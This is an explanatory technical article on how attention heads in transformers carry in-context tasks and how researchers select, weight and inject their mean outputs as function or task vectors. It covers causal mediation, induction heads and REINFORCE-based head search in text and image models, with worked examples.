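# Choosing and weighting attention heads to represent a task in transformers

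## How attention heads carry a task and how their outputs can be combined

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that take in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. If a prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, such a model can often do the task on a new input with no change to its parameters, an ability called in-context learning. Since 2023 several groups have tried to capture what the model infers from the examples in a vector, a list of numbers that they can put back into the model when the prompt contains no examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built such vectors from the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, has 448 heads, and the largest Llama 2 has 5,120. Much of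 the later work concerns which heads to use and how much weight to give each.

### From an antonym prompt to the last token

*Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example prompt "vanish → appear, short → tall, increase →", which a capable model continues with "decrease". The prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer it from the two completed pairs. This is a few-shot prompt, while the query alone, "increase →", would be a zero-shot prompt. Todd and colleagues took queries that GPT-J answers correctly after ten examples, drawn from six simple tasks. Without the examples, the model got only 5.5 per cent of them right.

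Each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. The model is a sequence of layers, each of which adds its output to that vector. A layer contains a set of attention heads that operate in parallel and a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position (here the last arrow) into a probability for each possible next token. The word "tall" is a few positions earlier, and feed-forward networks cannot move information between positions, so anything the examples contribute to the answer must come through attention heads.

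Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what a head does in three steps. It computes a value vector from the residual stream at each position, then averages those vectors using attention weights that sum to one. The output projection matrix then converts the average, which often has 64 or 128 coordinates, into a vector as wide as the residual stream, which can have thousands. If a head at the last arrow puts a weight of 0.45 on "appear" and 0.45 on "tall", its output is almost entirely a blend of what the model has computed at those two positions.

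*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how literally this blending can be taken. The researchers blocked attention so that the last position could draw only on the query and one example, then recorded the summed output of a set of task-relevant heads. They repeated this for each example to get one vector per example. In Gemma 2 2B, a weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction). It also recovered most of the full vector's effect when injected into zero-shot prompts. The examples did not all contribute equally. When some of them fitted two tasks at once, such as copying a word and altering its letters, the heads' attention shifted towards the examples that settled which task it was.

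There is also good evidence that in-context learning depends on such heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ablated (disabled) heads in 12 language models and measured what the models could no longer do. Few-shot performance depended mainly on function-vector heads, which have a high average indirect effect (a measure of how much a single head's output helps the model recover the right answer). Induction heads, which find and copy earlier tokens, mattered less.

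### Why a layer's attention output splits by head

The usual description of a transformer hides the separate contributions. A layer stacks the outputs of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies that vector by one large output matrix W. Suppose there are two heads, with outputs o₁ and o₂. Cut W into two blocks of columns, W₁ for the coordinates that come from the first head and W₂ for those from the second. Each column of W multiplies exactly one coordinate of the stacked vector, and each coordinate belongs to one head, so

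W · [o₁ ; o₂] = [W₁ W₂] · [o₁ ; o₂] = W₁o₁ + W₂o₂

The same argument holds with more heads, each of which adds a term. Elhage and colleagues use this exact identity to treat heads as independent components that each add their own projected output Wⱼoⱼ to the residual stream. Some models also add a constant bias vector after the projection. This vector belongs to no head, and it cancels whenever an altered layer is compared with the original.

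A researcher can therefore change one head's term without changing the other terms in the layer's attention output. Todd and colleagues write the new residual stream as the sum of the old one, the feed-forward network's output, and the projected head outputs.

However, only that sum is exact. Later layers rescale the residual stream and apply nonlinear functions to it, so the effects of several heads on the final answer need not add up. Two heads that each barely change the answer may change it considerably together. In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier methods for missing such interactions by evaluating one intervention at a time.

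### The mean output of a head

A head's output on a single prompt reflects both the task and that prompt's example words, their order, and the query. To reduce the influence of these details, researchers run many few-shot prompts for one task and average the head's output at the last token of each. This average is the mean head output, written t below. Todd and colleagues average over 100 prompts of ten examples each. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) normally use 50 prompts in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*.

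*Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) shows a second use for averaging, in models that take images as well as text. Images use many tokens, so a single prompt has room for only a few. A mean over many prompts can draw on more examples than the model could process at once.

Huang and colleagues and Park and colleagues average head outputs before the output projection, while Todd and colleagues average them after it. For a sum of means, both orders give the same vector because the projection is linear. In the formulas below, Wt is the projected mean output.

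An average also keeps everything else that the prompts have in common. For example, all the antonym prompts end in an arrow, and a head may produce much the same output at an arrow whatever the task. So a large mean output is weak evidence that a head carries the task. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, corrected for this by estimating what a head would output on average, given the tokens involved, and subtracting it. They then chose heads by the size of the remainder and injected the remainders in place of the raw means. The accuracy was comparable to choosing heads through causal mediation, the procedure behind function vectors. Wang and colleagues use the head outputs from each individual prompt instead of an average, because they want to trace what each example adds.

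### Four operations on the means

Suppose a researcher has each head's mean output t for the antonym task and runs the zero-shot prompt "increase →", on which each head produces an output o. The researcher wants to use t to make the model behave as though it had seen examples of the task. Published methods do this with one of four operations.

Todd and colleagues pick a small set of heads and add the unweighted sum of their projected means, Wⱼtⱼ, to the residual stream. This sum is the function vector. Saglam and colleagues use a weighted sum, which multiplies each projected mean by its own weight wⱼ, which can be any real number. Both methods add to the heads' current outputs without replacing them.

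Replacement works differently: it discards a head's current output o and puts the mean t in its place. Hojel and colleagues do this, and so do Huang and colleagues, whose "task vector" is really a pair, made up of a set of mean outputs and the list of heads that receive them. Each head is either in the set or out of it, which makes this a hard selection. Park and colleagues use a soft selection instead, with a value α between 0 and 1 for each head, and they interpolate:

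new output = (1 − α)o + αt

The head keeps its current output at α = 0, and the mean replaces that output completely at α = 1. Replacement is therefore interpolation with every α set to 0 or 1.

The per-head decomposition makes it easy to see what interpolation does to a layer. Project the new output of head j and rearrange:

Wⱼ[(1 − αⱼ)oⱼ + αⱼtⱼ] = Wⱼoⱼ + αⱼWⱼ(tⱼ − oⱼ)

The first term on the right is what the head would have contributed anyway. Summing over the heads, the layer's attention output changes by

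Σⱼ αⱼWⱼ(tⱼ − oⱼ)

A weighted sum changes the residual stream by Σⱼ wⱼWⱼtⱼ, where tⱼ is head j's mean output and Wⱼ is its output projection. Interpolation also adds a fraction of the mean, but it subtracts the same fraction of the head's current output, oⱼ. If a head has the same weight in both formulas, its two contributions are equal only if that weight is zero or its current projected output, Wⱼoⱼ, is zero.

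### A two-head example

This example uses a layer with two heads and, to keep the arithmetic short, a residual stream with two coordinates. The projected mean outputs are (2, 0) for the first head and (0, 1) for the second. On the current prompt, the heads produce projected outputs of (1, 0) and (0, 3), so the layer's attention output is their sum, (1, 3).

Now add the means with weights 0.5 and −1. The change is 0.5 × (2, 0) − 1 × (0, 1) = (1, −1).

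We can instead interpolate with α = 1 for the first head and α = 0.5 for the second. The projected differences between mean and current output are (1, 0) and (0, −2), so the change is 1 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, −2) = (1, −1). The two interventions have the same effect on the layer, so all later computations are also the same.

| Operation | Values for the two heads | Change in the layer | New attention output |
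|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted sum | both heads included | (2, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Weighted sum | 0.5 and −1 | (1, −1) | (2, 2) |
| Replacement | both heads replaced | (1, −2) | (2, 1) |
| Interpolation | 1 and 0.5 | (1, −1) | (2, 2) |

In the example, both interventions lower the second head's output along its direction, which was 3, above its average of 1 on the task. But someone who saw only the weight of −1 might conclude that the head works against the task, while someone who saw only the α of 0.5 might conclude that it helps at half strength. Heads that work against the right answer do exist, and *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) calls them "cancellers", but the sign of a weight is not enough to identify one.

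The match also doesn't carry over to other prompts. If the heads produced exactly their mean outputs, interpolation would change nothing for any values of α, but the weighted sum would still add (1, −1). An additive weight also depends on the length of the vector it multiplies, so if a head's mean output were twice as long, half the weight would have the same effect. A weight can therefore be interpreted only together with its operation, and a ranking of heads by additive weight may not resemble a ranking by α, even when both methods solve the task equally well.

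### Where the result goes back in

The chosen heads usually sit in several layers, so their mean outputs could be added back at different layers. Todd and colleagues use aggregated injection, which sums the means into one vector and adds it to the residual stream at a single layer. They add it about a third of the way through the network. The means can be summed because all projected outputs have the same width. Adding them at one layer is reasonable to the extent that nearby layers represent information in similar ways, and Todd and colleagues cite earlier evidence that swapping adjacent transformer layers changes little.

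Distributed injection instead puts each head's contribution back at its own head or layer. Saglam and colleagues compute a weighted sum for each layer and add it at that layer, while replacement and interpolation act on the heads in place. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) return each mean to the location it came from, so there is no need to search for a good injection layer. They measured higher accuracy than with aggregated injection.

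The two schemes can behave differently even with identical heads and weights. If one of the chosen heads is in layer 15 and the aggregated vector is injected at layer 9, layers 10 to 15 process a contribution that would not exist until layer 15 in an ordinary run. Distributed injection keeps the original order, but a change in an early layer alters what later heads receive, so the current output o in the interpolation formula is no longer the one the unmodified model would have produced.

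All these methods use a chosen set of heads, whereas the task vector of Hendel and colleagues comes directly from the residual stream, as *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains. Copying the whole stream at one layer includes everything earlier layers have added at that position, including information about the query word, and provides no way to keep one head's contribution while dropping another's.

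Building a task representation from attention heads requires choosing which heads to include, how to weight them, and where to inject the result. These choices can be made separately. Huang and colleagues compute mean activations from prompts full of examples but select heads using prompts in the format of the final task, which may contain no examples. Pham and colleagues vary the choice of heads and the form of injection independently. Function vectors use the simplest weighting and injection, giving every chosen head a weight of one and injecting the result at a single layer, so the main decision left is how to rank the heads.

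## Function vectors: ranking heads by causal mediation

Before choosing individual heads, Todd and colleagues averaged GPT-J's entire residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added the average at layer 12 while the model processed a zero-shot prompt. The model gave the right antonym 24.3 per cent of the time, so something in the stream at that position encodes the task. To find which heads put it there, they used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the cause is the set of examples in the prompt, the effect is the probability of the right answer, and the possible intermediate steps are GPT-J's 448 heads.

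### The procedure

The first step is to compute each head's mean output for each task k over 100 prompts with correct examples. Here āⱼ(k) denotes the projected mean of head j, written Wⱼtⱼ above, and aⱼ denotes the head's projected output on a single prompt. The researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly, because its activations on other prompts may not contain a usable representation of the task.

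Then they corrupted the examples by shuffling the answers. The prompt "vanish → appear, short → tall, increase →" might become "vanish → tall, short → appear, increase →". The words and arrows are the same, but the pairs no longer show a rule, so the model is less likely to answer "decrease".

Now comes the patching. The researchers ran the model on a corrupted prompt p̃, overwrote the output of one head with its clean mean, and let the rest of the network compute as usual. The causal indirect effect of the head is the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer y:

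CIEⱼ(p̃) = P(y | p̃, with aⱼ set to āⱼ(k)) − P(y | p̃)

If the model gives "decrease" a probability of 0.08 on the corrupted prompt and 0.13 after the patch, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.05. This includes the head's indirect effects, because the patch also changes the outputs of later heads.

Todd and colleagues repeated this on 25 corrupted prompts for each of 18 tasks and took the mean, which is the average indirect effect:

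AIEⱼ = (1/18) Σₖ (1/25) Σ CIEⱼ(p̃)

The inner sum runs over the corrupted prompts of task k. The heads with the highest AIE form a set A, and the function vector for a task is the plain sum of their means on that task:

vₖ = Σ āⱼ(k), over the heads j in A

They added vₖ to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J. The set of heads A is the same for every task, and only the heads' mean outputs change.

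The choice of corrupted prompt affects which heads score well. Shuffled answers still show what kind of word should come next, such as a French noun or a capital city. A head that conveys only this adds little to the corrupted prompt, so it should score low even if it would be useful on a zero-shot prompt, which has no examples to show the format.

The procedure also takes a lot of compute, because it requires a separate run for every head on every corrupted prompt. GPT-J requires 448 × 25 × 18 = 201,600 patched runs, compared with 1,800 runs to collect the means. The largest Llama 2 would require about 2.3 million with the same tasks and prompts. In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues report that creating a function vector took 40 minutes for their smaller models and four hours for the larger ones. Later methods speed up the ranking by estimating each head's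 effect from gradients.

### The ten heads in GPT-J

Todd and colleagues kept ten heads, about 2 per cent of the total, because adding more barely raised accuracy on most tasks. The best head had an AIE of only about 0.053, so no single head came close to restoring the task.

Most of the ten lie in the early-middle layers. At the last token they attend mainly to the answers in the examples ("appear" and "tall" in the antonym prompt). Induction heads would do something similar, since they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. To check for induction heads, the researchers gave the model repeating sequences of random tokens and measured how much attention each head put on the token an induction head would copy. Three of the ten, in layers 8, 12 and 24, scored high (0.49, 0.56 and 0.31).

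The function vectors worked well by the standards of 2023. The table gives their average accuracy on the six earlier tasks, including antonyms, English–French translation and country capitals. It again counts only queries that the model answers correctly after ten examples, so 100 per cent would mean the vector fully replaces the examples.

| Model | Heads summed | Zero-shot, without and with the vector | Shuffled examples, without and with the vector |
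|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 of 448 | 5.5% → 57.5% | 39.1% → 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 50 of 2,816 | 6.7% → 57.1% | 32.5% → 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 of 5,120 | 8.2% → 83.8% | 52.3% → 96.5% |

Choosing heads clearly helped, since GPT-J reached 57.5 per cent on the zero-shot prompts with the ten heads and only 9.5 per cent with the average of the whole residual stream. The large gap between the zero-shot and shuffled columns may come partly from the ranking, which favours heads that supply the rule over heads that supply the format.

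Individual tasks varied widely around the averages. On GPT-J, the vector for capitals reached 83.2 per cent and the vector for past tenses only 19.7 per cent. The vectors for some other tasks, such as synonyms and sentiment, had hardly any effect. But the vectors did carry over to prompts unlike the ones they came from. When GPT-J continued a sentence of the form 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised the share of continuations containing the antonym from 1.5 to 55.2 per cent.

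The antonym vector also can't work by shifting each word's representation to that of its opposite. If adding v to the representation of "big" gave "small", then adding v to "small" would have to give "big" again, so 2v, and therefore v, would be zero. Since one fixed vector produces antonyms in both directions, later layers must do the conversion. This is consistent with the finding that the vectors had almost no effect when the researchers added them in the last third or so of the network, where few layers remain to act on them.

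Injecting at layer 9 adds the contribution of the head in layer 24 15 layers early. Todd and colleagues found that adding each head's mean at its own layer instead worked about as well in GPT-J, though somewhat worse on French and better on past tenses. Later evidence favours separate injection more strongly. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports an average transfer of 0.570 with a separate injection for each head and 0.442 with a single summed vector, over 72 paired comparisons.

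### What the ranking can miss

If two heads each supply half of what the model needs and neither half is useful alone, patching them one at a time gives both an AIE of zero, so the ranking misses them. Two heads that carry the same information can also both score high, and the sum then includes that information twice while leaving out a lower-ranked head that carries something new.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes what looks like a division of labour of this kind. The task was off-by-one addition, in which the examples show sums that are all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. After 16 examples, the model followed this rule on 86 per cent of new sums. With six particular heads ablated, it followed the rule on none and returned to ordinary addition with perfect accuracy. Each of the six contributes a different piece of the "+1". Todd and colleagues' method picks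 none of them. The two analyses also used different tasks, so this doesn't prove that the method missed these heads because it patches one head at a time.

Averaging over tasks is the other likely reason for such a miss. If a head raises the right answer's probability by 0.30 on one task and does nothing for the other 17, its AIE is about 0.017. A head that adds 0.02 on every task ranks above it, even when the task at hand is the one that needs the first head. This may not matter much in GPT-J, where Todd and colleagues found fairly consistent heads across tasks. But Da Silva and colleagues found that quite different heads ranked highest for different tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, so a shared set seems much harder to justify there.

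I think equal weighting is the least natural of the three choices, because the procedure has already computed a graded score for every head.

The sum includes the tenth head at full weight and excludes the eleventh, even if their scores are nearly equal. Because the sum is unweighted, heads with longer mean output vectors contribute more to it, regardless of their AIE. The sum also leaves out every head with a negative effect, which *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* calls a canceller.

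### Function-vector heads against induction heads

These results don't show how much the model depends on these heads when it is given real examples. An influential 2022 account attributed in-context learning to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared this explanation with the function-vector one in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, measured by the attention test on repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, which is the AIE.

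The top 2 per cent of heads by function-vector score and the top 2 per cent by induction score were mostly different heads. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and the others had 5 to 15 per cent. The two scores are still related. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Ablating induction heads will therefore often remove heads that also contribute somewhat to the function vector.

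To deal with this, Yin and Steinhardt skipped any head in the top 2 per cent by function-vector score when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. They ablated between 1 and 20 per cent of all heads, replacing each head's output with its average across tasks, and measured accuracy on ten-example prompts. They computed the function-vector scores on 26 tasks and tested the ablations on 19 others.

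Without exclusion, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads. With exclusion, in models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about the same damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt accuracy badly. The gap between induction heads and function-vector heads grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two mattered about equally.

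The comparison slightly favors function-vector heads, because the function-vector score already measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score only describes where a head attends. Testing on separate tasks doesn't remove that advantage. Still, the exclusion result is hard to explain if induction heads are mainly responsible for few-shot performance in the larger models.

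Earlier researchers reached a different conclusion partly because they had often measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, on this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with scale.

In seven Pythia models, which come with saved checkpoints from training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, and these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. But heads that ended up as strong induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout training.

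Yin and Steinhardt favour the guess that induction is a simpler mechanism that some heads abandon once they learn a better one. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never showed much induction. Alternatively, the heads might perform both functions, with their induction scores falling as their attention spreads over more uses. But ablating function-vector heads without notable induction behaviour does serious damage, which we wouldn't expect if this were true. Removing induction heads during training would be a more direct test.

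Training methods also affect how much each type of head matters. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations on three models built to the same 3-billion-parameter design. One was an ordinary transformer, one grew during training by duplicating layers, and one ran a block of layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance than induction heads did. However, ablating larger fractions of the induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one.

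### Results on 36 models

Heads can matter to a model even if adding their summed mean outputs doesn't reliably control it. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using 11 tasks similar to those in the original study. They compared each vector's zero-shot accuracy with the same model's five-shot accuracy. The table shows how many model-task combinations reached a given fraction of that accuracy.

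| Method | 50% of five-shot accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Residual-stream task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The search covered the injection layer, the number of heads (from 2 to 1,024) and a multiplier for the vector's strength (from 0.5 to 64). The results are generous because they use the best setting found for each combination, yet about a quarter of the combinations never reached half of the five-shot accuracy. Translation out of English was especially poor in many models.

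The number of heads required varied widely. For capitals of countries, GPT-J came close to its best result with two heads. Mistral 7B v0.3 showed no real benefit until the vector included 128, and it kept improving up to 512, half of its heads. Da Silva and colleagues take this as evidence that the task information isn't always confined to a few heads. The ranking could also have put the useful heads far down the list, and adding heads in ranked order can't distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers found no clear pattern linking the number of heads required to the models' architectures, including the number of layers and the type of attention.

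The success in GPT-J doesn't generalize well, at least with the same procedure. The rise from 20 to 52 per cent in the 90 per cent column suggests that many of the failures came from poor settings rather than a lack of task information. The 2023 results suggest that causal mediation can find a good set of heads in some models but may not do so in a new one.

### Whether one vector is enough

Todd and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, and most of their tasks have one-word answers. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) assembled 3,096 tasks with a much wider range, from classifying topics to rewriting sentences. They tested Llama 3 8B with vectors copied from the whole residual stream at layer 15, and used another language model to grade the answers. The vectors worked well on some tasks, such as turning "It's crucial to save water"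 into "Save water", but achieved almost nothing on others. When asked to categorize "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model with examples labelled the banana as a fruit and the shark as an animal, but with the vector it only listed the three words in different orders.

Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that such tasks consist of several subtasks, each with its own vector. They tested this on 100 descriptions of cars, from which the model had to extract the colour, city and model name in a fixed format. In one condition they injected a single vector at the arrow before the answer. In another they injected a different vector at each step, copied from the matching position in a worked example's answer. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token.

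| Token to predict | No vector | Single vector | Vector for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The label "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The label "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector made almost no difference. The comparison wasn't quite fair, though, because the step-by-step vectors entered the network right before each token that counted, while the single vector entered only once, at the start. A fairer comparison would inject the same vector at every step, as Todd and colleagues did to generate longer continuations with function vectors. Repetition might help the model keep to the format, but one fixed vector would still have to prompt for a colour at one step and a city at another.

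The experiment also used only one model and didn't select heads, so it doesn't directly test function vectors. But function vectors have the same weakness if their mean activations come only from the last token before the answer. The average then leaves out anything the model works out about the task later, while writing the answer, and choosing or weighting heads differently can't recover it.

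## Visual task vectors: searching for heads by trial and reward

Hojel and colleagues searched over whole sets of heads instead of ranking heads individually. They sampled sets at random, measured how well the model did the task with each one, and made sets that worked more likely to be sampled. Most of their experiments used an image model, MAE-VQGAN, which processes all parts of an image at once and so has no equivalent of the last token in a text prompt. They therefore had to find both which heads to intervene on and where in the image to do it.

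### A model that completes image grids

*Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting* (Bar, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2022) introduced MAE-VQGAN, a transformer that fills in missing parts of an image. A user gives it a task by building a two-by-two grid. The top row might show a photo of a dog and its silhouette. The bottom left holds the query, say a photo of a horse, and the bottom right is blank. If the model infers the task correctly, it fills the blank with a silhouette of the horse.

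This ability depended on the training data. Bar and colleagues trained the model on 88,645 figures from computer-vision papers, many of which show an image beside a processed version of it. When the task was to pick out the main object, the model's predictions overlapped with the correct answers by 24 to 30 per cent, compared with 2 to 7 per cent for the same design trained only on ordinary photographs.

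The model's 24-layer encoder processes the visible parts of the grid. Its 8-layer decoder also has tokens for the blank part and predicts what belongs there. Each layer has 16 heads, for a total of 512. Hojel and colleagues used four tasks: segmentation (separating an object from its background), brightening a darkened photo, colouring a greyscale one, and filling in a black square. They wanted the model to do each task from the query alone, with some head outputs replaced by their means for that task.

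### Scoring heads by how much they vary with the task

Before searching, the researchers scored each head to find those whose output depends on the task and little else. The score was the ratio of the output's variance across tasks to its average variance within a task. The top head, in the decoder, scored 2.17, and its outputs formed clear clusters by task. Outputs of the lowest-scoring heads, in layer 2, didn't cluster by task. The published formula uses the total variance as the numerator, which would keep the ratio at about 1 or more. Some reported scores are as low as 0.02, so the calculation presumably used only the variance between tasks.

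A head that responds only to colour would also score well, because silhouettes have different colours from photographs. When Hojel and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring outputs, the model did worse on all four tasks than when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen outputs. They suspect that the model also needs outputs that convey the grid's layout, which the score doesn't identify.

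### The search

Trying every subset is out of the question, since 512 heads have 2⁵¹² subsets, or about 10¹⁵⁴. The actual search was larger still, because a head produces an output at every image token. Hojel and colleagues sorted the tokens into three groups: a single summary token, the 49 tokens of the query, and the 49 tokens of the blank quadrant, which exist only in the decoder. A "position" below means one head at one group of tokens. There are 768 positions in the encoder and 384 in the decoder, so the search has 1,152 yes-or-no choices to make. It works like this:

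1. Give each position i an adjustable number θᵢ, called a logit, and convert it to a probability pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵢ)). All logits start at −1, which gives a probability of about 0.27.
2. For each position, draw αᵢ = 1 with probability pᵢ and αᵢ = 0 otherwise (a Bernoulli variable). The full list of draws, α, is a mask.
3. Run the model on a query with no example, replacing the output with the task mean wherever αᵢ = 1. Compare the resulting image with the right answer to get a loss ℓ(α).
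4. Do this for 32 masks on each of ten images, then use the 320 losses to adjust the logits.

The researchers ran 600 rounds for each task, which took 192,000 runs of the model. Causal mediation needs only slightly more runs to cover all 18 of its tasks on GPT-J. Every 50 rounds, the researchers tested the current probabilities on held-out images, and they kept the version that did best. They then drew the final set of heads at random from those best probabilities.

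### The REINFORCE gradient

Adjusting the logits requires the gradient of the average loss. Ordinary backpropagation can't supply it, because each αᵢ jumps between 0 and 1. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with a rule called REINFORCE, which differentiates the probabilities of the choices instead. The average loss is a sum over all masks:

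L(θ) = Σ P(α) ℓ(α)

Only P depends on θ. Since the derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P, we can write ∇P as P ∇log P, and so

∇L(θ) = Σ P(α) ℓ(α) ∇log P(α)

This is again an average over masks, so sampling can estimate it. The draws are independent, so log P(α) is a sum with one term per position, αᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − αᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ). The derivative of that term with respect to θᵢ is simply αᵢ − pᵢ. The estimated gradient for position i is therefore

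gᵢ = average of ℓ(α)(αᵢ − pᵢ) over the sampled masks

and the update subtracts a multiple of gᵢ from θᵢ. Statisticians call the derivative of a log-probability a score, hence the name "score-function estimator", which *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) treats as another name for REINFORCE. The rule uses only the value of the loss, so it works even for measures that have no useful gradient.

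### One update by hand

Take two heads, A and B, with these losses:

| Head A | Head B | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 1.0 |
| replaced | kept | 0.4 |
| kept | replaced | 1.2 |
| replaced | replaced | 0.6 |

Replacing A lowers the loss by 0.6 and replacing B raises it by 0.2. Both logits start at 0, so both probabilities are 0.5. The gradient averaged over all four masks is −0.15 for A and 0.05 for B, so the update should raise A's logit and lower B's.

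Now suppose the two sampled masks are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with losses of 0.4 and 0.6:

g for A = ½[0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5] = 0.25

g for B = ½[0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 0.5] = 0.05

With a step size of 1, A's logit falls to −0.25 and its probability to 0.44, even though A is the useful head. This happens because all the losses are positive, so the update lowers the probability of whatever was sampled, and both masks replaced A. If the masks had been (0, 0) and (0, 1), the estimate for A would have been −0.55. The two estimates average to the correct −0.15, but each is off by 0.40.

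A baseline is a number subtracted from every loss before the multiplication. If the average loss in earlier rounds was 0.8, the two losses become −0.4 and −0.2. The estimates become −0.15 for A and 0.05 for B, both exactly right. The other pair of masks gives the same estimates. Subtracting a constant introduces no bias because αᵢ − pᵢ averages to zero, as *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) explains. Williams reports that an adaptive baseline can greatly speed up learning.

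The baseline doesn't remove all the noise. With masks (1, 0) and (0, 1), the estimate for B is 0.2 even with the baseline, four times too large, because B was replaced only when A wasn't. With 1,152 positions, the effects of all the others add noise to the estimate for each one. A baseline can also increase the noise. In a two-choice example in *ABC* (2026), the right choice earns 1 and the wrong one 0. Subtracting the average reward removes all the variance when both choices are equally likely, but increases it when the right choice has a probability above two thirds.

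The update Hojel and colleagues give has no baseline, so it relies on averaging over 320 runs to reduce noise. Later methods instead use gradients computed through the model, and these gradients usually vary much less, according to *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024).

### Results on four visual tasks

The table compares ways of choosing positions. The segmentation column shows overlap with the right answer (higher is better), and the other columns show mean squared error (lower is better).

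| Method | Segmentation | Brightening | Colouring | Filling in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with one example | 0.338 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.550 |
| Random positions | 0.170 | 3.000 | 3.025 | 2.350 |
| Highest variance scores | 0.150 | 4.875 | 4.250 | 3.900 |
| Causal mediation | 0.230 | 0.825 | 0.895 | 1.750 |
| Greedy search | 0.320 | 0.600 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| REINFORCE, one set for all tasks | 0.325 | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.558 |
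| REINFORCE, one set per task | 0.353 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.480 |

With a separate set of heads for each task, the model performed better than it did with an example in the prompt. Its error on brightening fell by a third, but the gain on segmentation was tiny, and there was no gain on two of the four test splits.

The search had advantages that make its win over the prompt less surprising. The prompt contained one randomly chosen example, while the search used ten images with answers and means from 100 prompts, and it optimized the same measures that the table reports. Squared error also favors muted or blurry images, and the researchers noticed some among the results.

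The comparison with causal mediation is informative, but it doesn't isolate the effect of REINFORCE. Hojel and colleagues used the top 25 per cent of positions for causal mediation, a far larger share than the 2 per cent of heads in GPT-J's function vector, and replacing too many outputs may hurt performance. The greedy search also beat causal mediation on every task. It starts from the best of 100 random masks in the 17 layers with the highest variance scores, then switches positions one at a time and keeps the changes that help. Much of the improvement may therefore come from testing positions together, whether with REINFORCE or another search method.

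The search also worked on text. On Llama 2 7B, Hojel and colleagues compared it with the published function-vector results:

| Method | Landmark to country | Present to past tense | Country to capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt | 88.0% | 96.7% | 95.1% |
| Function vector | 69.1% | 88.0% | 82.5% |
| REINFORCE search | 86.3% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

The two methods also inject head outputs differently, which could explain some of the gap.

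### Which parts of the model matter

Hojel and colleagues repeated the search with finer and coarser choices. The finest version had a separate choice for each token, about 32,000 in total, of whether to replace a head's output. In the coarsest, a head's output was replaced at every available token or at none.

| Unit of choice | Segmentation | Brightening | Colouring | Filling in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
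| One head at one token | 0.350 | 0.495 | 0.453 | 0.485 |
| One head at one group of tokens | 0.338 | 0.458 | 0.465 | 0.480 |
| One whole head | 0.245 | 0.942 | 0.857 | 0.885 |

Choosing whole heads did worse than the one-example prompt on every task. Replacing a head's output everywhere probably erases information about the query image that the model needs. The results for using one set per task seem to come from whichever of the two finer versions did better on each task. When token groups are used for every task, segmentation only ties with the one-example prompt.

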